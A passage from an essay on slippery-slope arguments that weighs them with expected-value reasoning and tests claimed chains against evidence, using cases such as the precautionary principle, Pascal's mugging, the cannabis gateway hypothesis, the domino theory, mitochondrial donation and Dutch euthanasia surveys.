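The limit may also make the resit less useful. Suppose it halves the benefit, and C is 40 times as bad as an unrestricted resit is good. If we count the full benefit as 1, the unrestricted resit is worth 1 − 0.057 × 40 = −1.28, the limited one is worth 0.5 − 0.0095 × 40 = 0.12, and refusing is worth 0. The colleague has shown that the original proposal was a mistake, but the school should adopt the limited version rather than refuse.

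B usually does some harm itself, since teachers would have to deal with all those demands. If B is twice as bad as the resit is good, its expected harm is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of the resit's benefit. That leaves 0.4 of the benefit, which C can outweigh if it is only about seven times as bad as the resit is good. If B is four times as bad, its expected harm of 1.2 already exceeds the benefit, so the colleague could drop the warning about meaningless grades and talk only about workload.

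The ratio is useful even when nobody can give a precise probability. Critics of research cloning fear that cloning embryos for medical research will make it easier to clone babies. DRZE's *Slippery Slope Arguments against Research Cloning* notes that concrete probabilities for such misuse are hard to find, and that whatever figure we assume, we still have to ask whether the risk is great enough, compared with the benefits, to justify a ban. A critic who wants a ban because he thinks the research would raise the chance of cloned babies by one percentage point must believe that cloned babies would be more than a hundred times as bad as the research is good.

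### When a mere possibility is supposed to be enough

Some people try to avoid estimating the probability by arguing that C is so terrible that any risk of it is reason enough to refuse A. LaFollette calls this the apocalyptic slippery slope, using van der Burg's term, and says that people have used it against the nuclear arms race, nuclear power, research on recombinant DNA and cloning.

He replies by taking the argument that nuclear power might lead to a meltdown, so we should do without it, and changing one part at a time. With a different outcome, it says that nuclear power might lead to the moral collapse of the country. With a different first step, it says that educating the poor might lead to a meltdown. These outcomes are terrible too, but the arguments are laughable because we have no evidence that the first step would bring them about. Almost any action could conceivably lead to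 disaster, so the badness of C cannot by itself be a reason against A.

A meltdown is more likely to come from a nuclear power station than from a school, but a defender who relies on this difference gives up the claim that a mere possibility is enough. We also can't tell from a mere possibility whether A raises or lowers the probability of C. Educating the poor could produce an engineer who makes a fatal mistake or one who prevents it. Without evidence, we have no reason to think that the first step makes the last outcome more likely, however large the loss would be.

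### Refusing also has a worst case

LaFollette imagines someone telling devoted parents not to go out for dinner without their children, because one evening out will lead to greater extravagances until they spend the children's college fund on a luxury cruise. He thinks the parents have more reason to fear the opposite habit of never going out without the children, which would hurt their marriage. Refusing a first step also has consequences, and some can be disastrous.

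*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes this central to its case against the precautionary principle, a popular rule for regulating risk. The principle has weak and strong versions. Sunstein does not object to the weak version, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration and under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. According to one conference declaration, if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety should stop it.

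Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too, so the principle forbids both an activity and a ban on it. Requiring long drug trials protects patients from dangerous drugs but lets others die waiting for good ones. Banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

In his example of arsenic in American drinking water, the government proposed to cut the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would cause over a hundred deaths a year, but the new one might prevent as few as five. The new limit also had a worst case. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even more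 arsenic. Some researchers also think expensive regulation causes deaths by making people poorer. One disputed estimate is one death for every $7.25 million spent, which would mean nearly thirty deaths a year from the new limit.

These figures support Sunstein's claim that both choices carry risks, but they don't show that the choices are equally dangerous. A hundred deaths are worse than thirty, and the two outcomes may not be equally likely. The worst cases leave us unable to choose only if we refuse to compare them. So anyone who warns against A has to consider what avoiding it may lead to, and anyone who points out a danger in avoiding A has to say how large and how likely that danger is.

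### Replies in defence of precaution

Defenders of the precautionary principle can say that it corrects a bias. Officials tend to neglect dangers that lie beyond the next few years, and people are often too optimistic about small risks. Sunstein grants that the principle sometimes helps in this way, but answers that it may be just as easy to neglect the people who would gain from the activity, such as poor families who might get cheaper and healthier food from genetically modified crops.

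Others defend the principle as a protection for the poor, who often suffer most from environmental damage. Sunstein agrees that this is a strong reason to act on climate change, but the principle can also work against the poor. For example, the European Union set strict limits on aflatoxin, a cancer-causing substance found in some imported food. Economists expected the limits to cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64%, and to prevent about one death a year in Europe, where liver cancer killed 33,000 people annually.

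The best reply concerns dangers whose probability nobody can determine. Economists call this uncertainty, as opposed to risk. The decision rule can't be applied directly because it needs a probability, so officials may leave the danger out. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2011) criticizes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for refusing to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements on the ground that it could not quantify the risk. Leaving a danger out in effect treats its probability as zero, which is usually a worse guess than a rough estimate.

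The maximin rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Sunstein accepts that it is sometimes sensible, for instance in national security. But following it directs money towards the dangers we understand least, because we can imagine the worst about them, and it may lead us to act when collecting more information would be better.

Maximin also supports worst-case chain arguments less than it seems to. In the resit example, grades may lose their meaning whether or not the school allows the resit. The worst result is therefore meaningless grades either way, but allowing the resit at least gives some students a second chance first, so maximin favours allowing it. Maximin can favour avoiding A only if doing so rules out C or makes the worst result less severe.

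Sunstein has since defended a narrower kind of precaution. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues for precautions against catastrophic worst cases, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In *Maximin* (2020), he still calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then recommend the same thing. He does not consider the problem of unknown probabilities solved, and *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) ends with what he describes as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

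### Pascal's mugging

One weakness of the decision rule is that a large enough loss will outweigh any benefit, however small the difference in probability, so a speaker with no evidence can try to win by describing a worse disaster. Yudkowsky called an extreme case of this Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes his version, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. The victim is almost sure that the threat is empty, but the mugger can make the number as large as they like.

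*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the man will keep his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly replies that the mugger is even less likely to pay that much.

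The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he believes that 2,000 happy days are exactly 2,000 times as good as one. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Multiplying the offer by its probability gives 100 days, which is 99 more than the money is worth to him, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Every number here is finite, so the result doesn't come from the paradoxes of infinity that affect Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

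Pascal could say that the probability that the mugger will keep a promise falls as fast as the promise's size grows. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue and let him try this. He chooses a formula under which no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then says that a vast number of his colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the total expected value becomes infinite. Pascal can find a new formula that handles this claim too, but his only reason for choosing it is that it lets him keep his wallet.

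Pascal could also ignore all probabilities below some threshold. Hiller and Hasan object that we can divide any ordinary danger into tiny pieces. The mugger may be about to knock Pascal out, but the chance of the blow landing in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute. If Pascal ignored every one of these chances, he would never step back. He might instead hold that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. That would let him refuse the mugger, but once an outcome was close to the limit, adding a million deaths would hardly make it worse. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) explores another defence, in which Pascal allows that he may have miscalculated his own expected utilities.

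Hiller and Hasan's solution is to consider what might follow from keeping the wallet as well as from handing it over. Some other being might reward Pascal with just as many happy days for keeping it, and he has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's story. The two fantastic possibilities cancel out, leaving only the ordinary value of ten livres. They also point out that a man with unlimited powers would hardly need to ask for a wallet, so his request is evidence against his claim.

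The same principle makes the difference between P(C|A) and P(C|not A) more important than P(C|A) alone, and it explains why it is a mistake to fear a meltdown from educating the poor. But the cancellation has to be almost perfect. With 1,000 quadrillion days at stake, paying would be worth ten happy days to Pascal even if it made the reward only one part in 100 quadrillion more likely. Hiller and Hasan accept that if the two sides did not balance, perhaps he should pay.

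Hiller and Hasan's reply is harder to apply when the story is realistic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Balfour replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing that everyday actions have a tiny but real chance of affecting the future of humanity. We can't assume that the remote effects of buying the pint exactly balance those of refusing. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of them do, and say their argument answers Balfour only to the extent that they do.

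### Small probabilities that do justify refusal

Some arguments from a small probability are not muggings. The EA Forum gives the example of voting, where the chance of deciding an election is tiny but the reasoning seems ordinary. Hiller and Hasan mention a frivolous drive, which is slightly more likely to worsen climate change than to reduce it. In both cases we know how the action could have its effect, and the opposite choice is not as likely to have the same effect.

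Sunstein says a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. The expected loss is one death. That risk could be reason enough to refuse an activity that would only make a product slightly cheaper, but not a vaccination programme that would save fifty lives. People may reasonably be somewhat more cautious than the expected loss suggests. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is only $19.80. They will pay extra to insure against a large loss, but not an unlimited amount.

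When we are uncertain how much A raises the probability of C, it helps to calculate the largest increase we should accept, which is the benefit of A divided by the loss from C. If C is 10,000 times as bad as A is good, we should refuse A when it raises the probability of C by more than one in 10,000. We then need only enough evidence to tell whether the true increase is above or below that figure. If every reasonable estimate lies between one in 1,000 and one in 50, we should refuse A. If the estimates run from one in a million to one in 50, more research is probably worthwhile, especially if we can postpone A.

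The decision can be easy, as in LaFollette's example of an alcoholic, sober for two years, who asks his counsellor whether he may have one drink at an office party. If a relapse would be 1,000 times as bad as missing the drink, she should say no as long as the drink would raise his chance of relapse by more than one in 1,000. His past attempts to "drink just once" repeatedly led him back to heavy drinking, so the true increase must be far larger. He loses very little by refusing, and refusing is unlikely to start a disaster of its own. LaFollette thinks the same advice would be too cautious for someone without that history.

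A nuclear meltdown would be far worse than one man's relapse, but the case for giving up nuclear power is less clear. We know how a meltdown could happen, unlike the harm predicted from educating the poor. But a country that gives up nuclear power loses a large supply of electricity, and LaFollette points out that it may then face very high prices or depend more on fossil fuels. Those results might be less terrible than a meltdown, but they are much more likely, so the expected loss could be larger.

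## How a claimed chain is tested against evidence

Weighing a meltdown against dearer electricity takes some idea of how likely each one is. Engineers have studied reactors for decades and can supply one. The colleague at the school has only a story about what students will do, and so do most people who warn of a chain. A critic can check such a story against what has happened elsewhere by asking five questions:

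1. Did C follow in places where people have already taken A?
2. Did C follow more often there than in places where people did not take A?
3. Can anyone observe the steps between A and C, and did they happen in that order?
4. Could something else have caused both A and C?
5. What result would the speaker accept as evidence against the claim?

Suppose the colleague answers that a nearby school allowed resits and its grades are now worthless. That is one case of C following A, but grades may have lost their value just as often at schools that refused resits. Comparing schools that allowed resits with schools that refused them gives a rough estimate of how much difference the first step makes. The middle steps can be checked too. If the nearby school's grades lost their value before anybody asked for a second resit, the colleague's story is wrong about that school, even though C came after A.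 Or a lenient head may have both allowed the resit and encouraged generous marking, in which case the resit did no harm. Finally, no result could disprove a claim that grades will suffer "eventually", so the colleague would need to predict something specific, such as half the students getting top marks within five years.

The critic also has to choose cases fairly. Anyone who looks backwards from a disaster will find some earlier event to call the first step. Volokh suggests also studying cases where a slide seemed plausible but never happened. He had planned to illustrate his own article with histories of real slides, but gave this up because it is hard to tell whether one change in the law caused another or whether the later change would have happened anyway.

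Sometimes people took the first step of a chain long ago, so we can check whether the later steps followed. When Congress required Americans to buy health insurance, opponents warned that it could make them buy broccoli next. The Incidental Economist's *The slippery slope* repeats Andrew Sabl's answer that Congress had long held that power and had never used it, since a broccoli law would be unpopular and unenforceable. This is the right kind of evidence, but Sabl's premise was in dispute. In 2012 a majority of the Supreme Court decided that the power to regulate commerce does not let Congress make people buy things, although the court upheld the insurance rule as a tax. The lack of a broccoli law is weaker evidence if Congress never clearly had the power to pass one.

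### Cannabis and harder drugs

The gateway hypothesis holds that using cannabis makes people more likely to go on to drugs such as cocaine and heroin. Someone who opposes legalizing cannabis for this reason also needs to show that legalization will lead people to use more of it.

According to *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use*, thirty years of American surveys kept finding that nearly every teenager who had taken cocaine and heroin had started with alcohol, then moved on to tobacco and then to cannabis. This finding concerns the probability that a heroin user has tried cannabis, but the gateway hypothesis depends on the probability that a cannabis user will try heroin. For example, if 400 of 1,000 young people try cannabis and 10 try heroin, all of them after cannabis, then only 2.5% of the cannabis users go on to heroin.

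Cannabis users take other drugs more often than non-users. *Genetic influences and causal pathways* (Galimberti, Levey and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of pooled data on 102,461 people in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, which found that the odds of going on to opioids were 2.76 times as high for cannabis users as for other people. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. *Effects of Cannabis Exposure on Adolescent Health and Development* reports that regular users are 100 times as likely as non-users to be exposed to other drugs. Neither figure shows that cannabis caused the difference.

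*The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use* lists three possible explanations for the link between early cannabis use and later use of other drugs. People who start young may be more inclined to take drugs of every kind, they may buy cannabis from dealers who also sell other drugs, or cannabis may affect the brain in a way that makes other drugs more appealing. If inclination explains the whole link, keeping teenagers away from cannabis won't make them any less likely to use heroin. If the dealers explain it, cannabis does lead to other drugs, but selling it in licensed shops might break the chain. We would expect legal cannabis to be as much of a gateway as illegal cannabis only if the effect on the brain explains the link.

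To test whether cannabis use leads to other drug use, some researchers compare twins, since they can't assign teenagers to smoke cannabis. Twins usually grow up in the same home, and identical twins have nearly the same genes. If the twin who uses more cannabis also uses more of other drugs, their shared upbringing can't explain the difference, and for identical twins neither can their genes. Lynskey, Heath and colleagues (2003), in *Escalation of Drug Use in Early-Onset Cannabis Users vs Co-twin Controls*, studied 311 Australian pairs in which only one twin had used cannabis before the age of 17. That twin's odds of other drug use, drug dependence and alcohol dependence were 2.1 to 5.2 times the other twin's. Adjusting for early drinking, depression, conduct disorder and several other risk factors hardly changed the result. The researchers thought the reason might be social, with early users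 getting easier access to other drugs and coming to see fewer barriers to taking them.

A larger and more recent study found a much weaker link. In *Limited Psychological and Social Effects of Lifetime Cannabis Use Frequency*, Zellers, Alexander and colleagues (2024) analysed data on 4,078 American twins whom researchers had followed since adolescence. They calculated each twin's average frequency of cannabis use up to 2014 and compared it with the twins' habits in 2018 to 2021, when the twins were between 25 and 49. The table gives the associations in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. A figure of 0.25 means people one standard deviation higher in cannabis use were typically 0.25 standard deviations higher in the outcome.

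| Outcome | Comparing individuals | Comparing twins with each other | Identical twins only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of cannabis use disorder | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Frequency of tobacco use | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Number of other illicit drugs used | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Comparing twins with each other removes about three-quarters of the association between cannabis use and use of other illicit drugs. The remaining association is small, with someone who used cannabis daily instead of once a year taking about 0.3 more kinds of illicit drug on average. The estimate of 0.04 among identical twins could be due to chance, but so could the gap between 0.04 and 0.06. The effect was also weaker among the 198 pairs whose cannabis use differed most, where a real effect ought to be easiest to see.

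The two twin studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured drug use over different periods. Lynskey and colleagues studied people who started using cannabis young and asked about all their later drug use, whereas Zellers and colleagues asked about the past year, when the average participant was 35. Early cannabis use may lead to some experimenting with other drugs in youth that most people later give up. Neither study can rule out causes that twins don't share, such as a friend who introduces only one of them to cannabis and then to cocaine.

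Genetic studies give the gateway hypothesis more support. Galimberti and colleagues used Mendelian randomization, a method that treats the genes people inherit as a natural experiment. Some genetic variants are more common among cannabis users. If cannabis causes opioid problems, people with these variants should have more opioid problems. Drug use can't change the genes people are born with, so the cause can't run the other way. The researchers inferred that cannabis use raises the risk of opioid use disorder, and they expect legalization to increase other kinds of problematic drug use.

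This inference works only if the variants affect opioid use through cannabis alone. A variant that makes people impulsive could lead them to use both drugs, which would look like a gateway effect. Reed, Wootton and Munafò (2021) name impulsivity as a possible common cause in their study of smoking and drinking, *Using Mendelian randomization to explore the gateway hypothesis*. The problem is especially serious for cannabis use disorder, which has a genetic correlation of 0.86 with opioid use disorder, where 1 would mean complete overlap. For ordinary cannabis use the correlation is only 0.30, but the estimated effect on opioid use disorder is much less certain.

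In *Recreational cannabis legalization has had limited effects*, Zellers, Ross and colleagues (2023) compared 240 pairs of twins in which one lived in a state where recreational cannabis was legal and the other did not. The twin in the legal state used cannabis more often, by 0.11 standard deviations, but the researchers detected no increase in the use of other illicit drugs. People in legal states also reported more financial distress than people elsewhere, but no more than their own twins did, so something other than the law probably explains the difference.

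This result is good news about legalization, but it is weak evidence about the gateway hypothesis. Living in a legal state raised cannabis use by 0.11 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of cannabis use adds about 0.06 standard deviations of other drug use. If legalization affects other drug use only through cannabis use, the expected increase is 0.11 × 0.06, or about 0.007 standard deviations. Even if the whole original association of 0.25 were causal, the increase would be less than 0.03. The standard errors for most of the twin comparisons were about 0.04, so the study could easily have missed an effect of either size. Many people took part in both studies, and most participants used little cannabis, so the results may not hold for heavy users or teenagers.

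The evidence for teenagers is mixed. *Medical cannabis legalization and the use of illicit drugs, alcohol, and tobacco* describes research by Cerdá and colleagues on American states that legalized medical cannabis. After legalization, younger adolescents used less cannabis and fewer other drugs, but older adolescents misused more prescription opioids.

*Questioning assumptions about the abuse potential of medical cannabis and cannabinoids* quotes a 2018 Library of Congress report, which concluded that nobody could yet claim a causal link between cannabis use and the use of other illegal drugs. The later studies make a small effect plausible, mainly for people who start young. Such an effect is a weak argument against legalizing cannabis for adults, because legalization seems to raise adult use only slightly and most adults who use cannabis never move on to other illegal drugs.

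### The domino theory

In the gateway debate, researchers can compare thousands of people, but predictions about war and diplomacy usually concern only a few countries, and nobody can rerun their histories.

At a press conference on 7 April 1954, a month before French forces lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, President Dwight Eisenhower explained why Indochina mattered to the United States by comparing the region to a row of dominoes. If the first one fell, he said, the last would certainly fall very quickly. He named Indochina, Burma, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Indonesia as a possible sequence, and said their loss would threaten Japan, Taiwan, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. Later presidents used this argument, which became known as the domino theory, to justify the war in Vietnam.

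In 1975 communists took over South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. All three had belonged to French Indochina, the first domino in Eisenhower's sequence, although some people count Cambodia and Laos as two more. None of the later dominoes fell. Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia stayed outside communist rule, as did all the countries that Eisenhower thought their loss would threaten. Burma's military government, in power since 1962, was socialist but was fighting communist rebels.

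Communism spread into Laos and Cambodia because North Vietnamese troops had fought in both countries and helped the local communists. Thailand and Malaysia had communist rebels too, but no North Vietnamese army fought beside them. The communist governments also fought each other instead of joining forces against the next country in the chain. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, and China attacked Vietnam a few weeks later.

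Defenders of the theory can say that the test came too late. Eisenhower was talking about 1954, and the United States then spent two decades trying to hold up the first domino. Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister of Singapore, argued that the American war gave his neighbours time to become richer and more stable. He may have been right. In Indonesia, the army destroyed one of the world's largest communist parties in 1965 and 1966, so the country was much less likely to turn communist in 1975 than it had been ten years earlier. But anyone who makes this defence gives up the certainty that Eisenhower claimed, and replaces a prediction that people could check with a claim about what would have happened without the war, which is far harder to test.

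In *The Democratic Domino Theory* (2009), Peter Leeson and Andrea Dean tested the more general idea that political change spreads between neighbours, using data on more than 130 countries from 1850 to 2000. They found that when the average level of democracy among a country's neighbours rises or falls, the country's own level moves in the same direction, but by only about 11% as much.

At that rate, the effect soon fades as it spreads from country to country. Suppose a country has four neighbours, and one of them drops 20 points on a scale of democracy while the others don't change. The neighbours' average falls by 5 points, so the country should fall by about 0.55 points. If the next country along also has four neighbours, the first country's fall should lower its score by only about 0.015 points. These are averages, and a few shocks may spread much further. The estimate also concerns democracy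 in general rather than communist revolutions, so we can't use it to tell what would have happened to Thailand in 1954. But anyone who predicts that a whole region will follow one country needs a reason to expect something very unusual.

Political change does sometimes spread from one country to another. In 1989 communist governments lost power in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania within a few months, and crowds in one country clearly encouraged crowds in another. But the governments also shared a weakness, because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that he would not send troops to save them. Someone who looked only at the order of events would attribute to the first government's fall much of what Gorbachev's policy caused.

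### Mitochondrial donation and "designer babies"

In 2015, British opponents of three-person babies called the vote to allow mitochondrial donation the first step towards designer babies. We can now begin to check that prediction. Walton judged the argument a stalemate because nobody had set out the steps between the vote and designer babies.

Parliament allowed the procedure only for women at risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease, and the fertility regulator has to approve each case. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle, at the only licensed clinic, reported the first results, eight babies born to seven women. At that time British law still barred clinics from implanting an embryo with altered nuclear DNA. The nucleus holds more than 99% of a person's genes, including those that influence height, looks and intelligence, while mitochondria have only 37. So in the first ten years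 Parliament had not taken the next step that opponents feared.

Ten years may be too short to test the claim. The clinic received its licence only in 2017, and if people change their minds because they see healthy children, that process had hardly begun by 2025. The opponents never said how long the slide would take or exactly what they would count as a designer baby. They could make the claim testable by predicting, for instance, that Parliament will let clinics alter nuclear genes by 2035, and by saying which earlier decisions would show that Parliament was moving towards this.

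Other countries offer a rough comparison. Australia legalized mitochondrial donation in 2022 and kept its ban on other inheritable changes to embryos. The first known children with deliberately edited nuclear genes were born in 2018 in China, which had not legalized mitochondrial donation. The scientist He Jiankui had tried to make them resistant to HIV with a gene-editing tool developed for other purposes, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Unless there is evidence that the British vote influenced him, perhaps by weakening a worldwide taboo, his experiment suggests that the gene editing of babies can happen independently of mitochondrial donation.

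The opponents have a better argument if they drop the forecast. Before 2015, a British politician could oppose any procedure on the ground that nobody should make genetic changes that children will inherit. Parliament gave up that principle when it voted. This is the kind of loss that Hinton's definition of a slippery slope describes, and it doesn't depend on what Parliament does next. But opponents of designer babies can still argue that editing nuclear genes is riskier, or that preventing a fatal disease differs from choosing a child's height.

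### Worries that people wrote down

People also build worst-case chains in private and rarely check them afterward. In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman asked 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder, a condition that involves constant worry that is hard to stop, to check theirs. The participants wrote down their worries when prompted for ten days, then tracked for 30 days whether those worries came true.

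In all, 91.4% of the predictions did not come true. The most common result was that none of a participant's predictions came true. Participants had also greatly overestimated how likely their worries were to come true.

The study was small, and everyone in it had an anxiety disorder, so the figure may not apply to other people. Keeping the journal was a treatment, which could have changed how the participants worried or judged the outcomes. A month is long enough to test the fear of failing an exam next week, but not the fear of dying alone. Participants could also act to prevent what they feared. Someone who fears missing a train may leave home early, catch it, and record the worry as untrue even though it was useful. The researchers also didn't limit the study to worries with several steps.

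Even if the figure were exact, some precautions would still be sensible. About one worry in twelve came true, and a one-in-twelve chance of a house fire would be an excellent reason to check the wiring. The method is more useful than the figure. Participants wrote down their predictions before they knew the results, and they counted failures as well as successes. A school could do the same by recording what staff expect from a new resit rule and checking the list after a year.

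### LaFollette's dilemma

LaFollette argues that someone with good evidence that A will lead to C can present it directly and gains nothing by talking about slippery slopes. A counsellor, for example, does better to remind a recovering alcoholic of his past relapses than to warn him of a slippery slope. Without such evidence, LaFollette argues, the speaker has given us no reason to believe the link, and talk of slopes works only by playing on people's fears or prejudices.

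He allows one exception, for listeners who couldn't follow the evidence. A speaker may reasonably offer them a slippery-slope argument as a simple substitute, as long as she could produce the evidence if someone asked. But he still thinks we would be wise to give up such arguments in moral and political debate, partly because people can use them against any reform. He quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who called the wedge objection "the trump card of the traditionalist". Williams thought that the stronger the case for a reform, the more likely its opponents were to fall back on the wedge, because they had no other objection left.

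LaFollette is right that the support comes from the evidence, but it doesn't follow that the speaker should drop the argument. When the counsellor lists the man's past relapses, she is still telling him to refuse a harmless-looking drink because it will probably lead to others and then to disaster. The relapses support the link premise of that chain. They would give him no reason to refuse the drink without the claim that it could start another relapse. LaFollette could reply that her case no longer counts as a slippery-slope argument, but then his dilemma is true mainly because he reserves the name for arguments without evidence.

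The dilemma also leaves out partial evidence, which is what most speakers have. A poll that found enough all-or-nothing voters would be a good reason to expect a slide from voluntary to compulsory identity cards, even if no country had ever tried voluntary ones. In Burgess's example, doctors know enough about drug tolerance to choose the safer drug without waiting to see what happens to the patient.

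### Deciding before the data arrive

Volokh's work, written two years before LaFollette's, contains an answer to him. Legislators and voters often have to decide before anyone has good data, and passing a new kind of law may be the only way to get data on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, part of a blog version of his article, argues that we shouldn't ignore the possible misuses of a reform when we don't fully know or control its consequences. It suggests that in some areas people might oppose even small changes unless the benefits look large, and should be ready to change their minds if someone shows that the benefits are large.

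The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* uses gun registration as an example. Gun registers seem to do little to reduce crime, so even a small chance that one would help the government confiscate guns could be a sensible reason for gun owners to oppose it. This applies the same decision rule, weighing a small benefit against a small chance of what the owners regard as a very large loss.

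People can reasonably act without proof, but they still need to estimate the risk, since refusing a reform can have unknown consequences too. A general presumption against small changes would also stop many good ones. Volokh recognizes this problem and calls it the slippery slope inefficiency. Voters may reject A even though most of them think it is a good idea, because some of them fear it will lead to B.

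When nobody has the data, a town can run a trial, such as putting up cameras for two years and then voting on whether to keep them. People who fear the later steps have a reason to distrust trials, since the trial is itself a first step. By the end of it, the town has paid for the cameras and its officials know how to use them, so the mechanisms Volokh describes may already be operating. A trial is a fair test only if the town can easily end it. It helps to decide beforehand what result would end the trial, and to require that the cameras come down unless people vote to keep them.

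### Who has to produce the evidence

When neither side has much evidence, the outcome often depends on which side has to find some. Walton treats this burden of proof as shifting between the two sides during the argument. The person who warns of C must first explain how A would lead there. Once they have filled in enough of the steps, the other side has to find a weak one or offer a counterargument.

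He sets out the British debate as three arguments. The first is that mitochondrial donation should be allowed because it would spare children from disease. The second is an objection to the first, the warning about designer babies. The third is a reply to that objection, that approving one procedure doesn't automatically mean approving others. If the reply succeeds, the case for approval is as strong as it was before the objection, but no stronger. Supporters of a reform sometimes talk as though defeating a bad objection had proved that the reform was good.

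Walton also argues that people have to rely on predictions whenever they decide what to do, as when they read the list of side effects on a bottle of pills. He therefore thinks it is too harsh to say, as a critic might, that we should ignore all warnings about the distant future because nobody can prove or disprove them. He concedes that a long chain is harder to support than an ordinary warning, since it reaches further ahead and has more parts that could fail.

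In the school example, the colleague might start by warning only that grades will end up meaning nothing. The teacher can fairly ask how that would happen, and doesn't have to prove that the grades are safe. If the colleague then produces records from three similar schools, where requests for resits doubled each term until the staff gave up checking them, the teacher has to respond to that evidence. If none of those schools had a written rule, the teacher can point that out, and the colleague then has to show that students get round written rules too, or accept that the records are about a different policy.

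How much evidence is enough depends on what each side stands to lose. If the school could stop offering the resit next term, the teacher might reasonably go ahead while the colleague is still collecting records. If the school were about to abolish exams permanently, a few reports of trouble elsewhere would be enough reason to wait.

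## Assisted dying as a test case

People have used slippery-slope arguments against assisted dying since at least the 1930s. Assisted dying covers euthanasia, in which a doctor gives a patient a lethal drug at the patient's request, and assisted suicide, in which a doctor supplies the drug and the patient takes it. Several places have allowed one or both for more than twenty years, so we can ask whether the feared results followed and whether they are just as common where the law never changed.

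Opponents often make three predictions at once, and each needs different evidence:

1. More people will die this way. To check this, we need the share of deaths before and after legalisation, including any assisted deaths that doctors kept secret while the practice was illegal.
2. More kinds of people will qualify. Laws, court rulings and official guidelines can show this, provided we look at every place that legalised and not just the ones that later widened their rules.
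3. Doctors will kill patients who have not asked to die. Official reports are little use here, since a doctor who did this would hardly report it. We need confidential surveys from before and after the law, and from countries without one.

### Deaths without a request

The Netherlands has the longest series of such surveys. Researchers surveyed doctors in 1990, 1995 and 2001, before its law took effect in 2002, and again in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2021. *Factors associated with requesting and receiving euthanasia* describes the 2015 survey, in which researchers took a sample of death certificates from August to November and sent a questionnaire to the doctor who had certified each death. Doctors returned 7,277 of the 9,351 questionnaires.

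The survey questions avoid the word "euthanasia" because doctors may disagree about what it means. They ask whether the patient died from a drug that a doctor gave, supplied or prescribed with the explicit purpose of hastening death, and whether the patient had explicitly requested this. The wording has stayed the same since 1990. *End-of-Life Practices in the Netherlands under the Euthanasia Act* (van der Heide, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and colleagues, 2007) reports the first survey after the law. *End-of-Life decisions in the Netherlands over 25 years* (van der Heide and van Delden, 2017) reviews the results up to 2015.

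| Year | Euthanasia (% of all deaths) | Life ended without explicit request (% of all deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1995 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 2001 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 2005 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 2010 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2015 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 2021 | 5.3 | about 0.3 |

Statistics Netherlands' *End-of-life care often involves pain or symptom management* reports that doctors used a drug to hasten death in 5.7% of all deaths in 2021. Subtracting euthanasia (5.3%) and assisted suicide (0.1%) gives the last figure, about 0.3%. Only 29% of doctors answered the survey that year, compared with 78% in 2015, so the estimate for such a rare practice is rough.

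Life-ending without a request therefore became less common after the law, while euthanasia became more common. The 2015 rate of 0.3% still means that roughly 440 people died this way, and opponents are right to find that disturbing. But the slippery-slope argument requires legalisation to have made such deaths more frequent, and in this series they fell by more than half.

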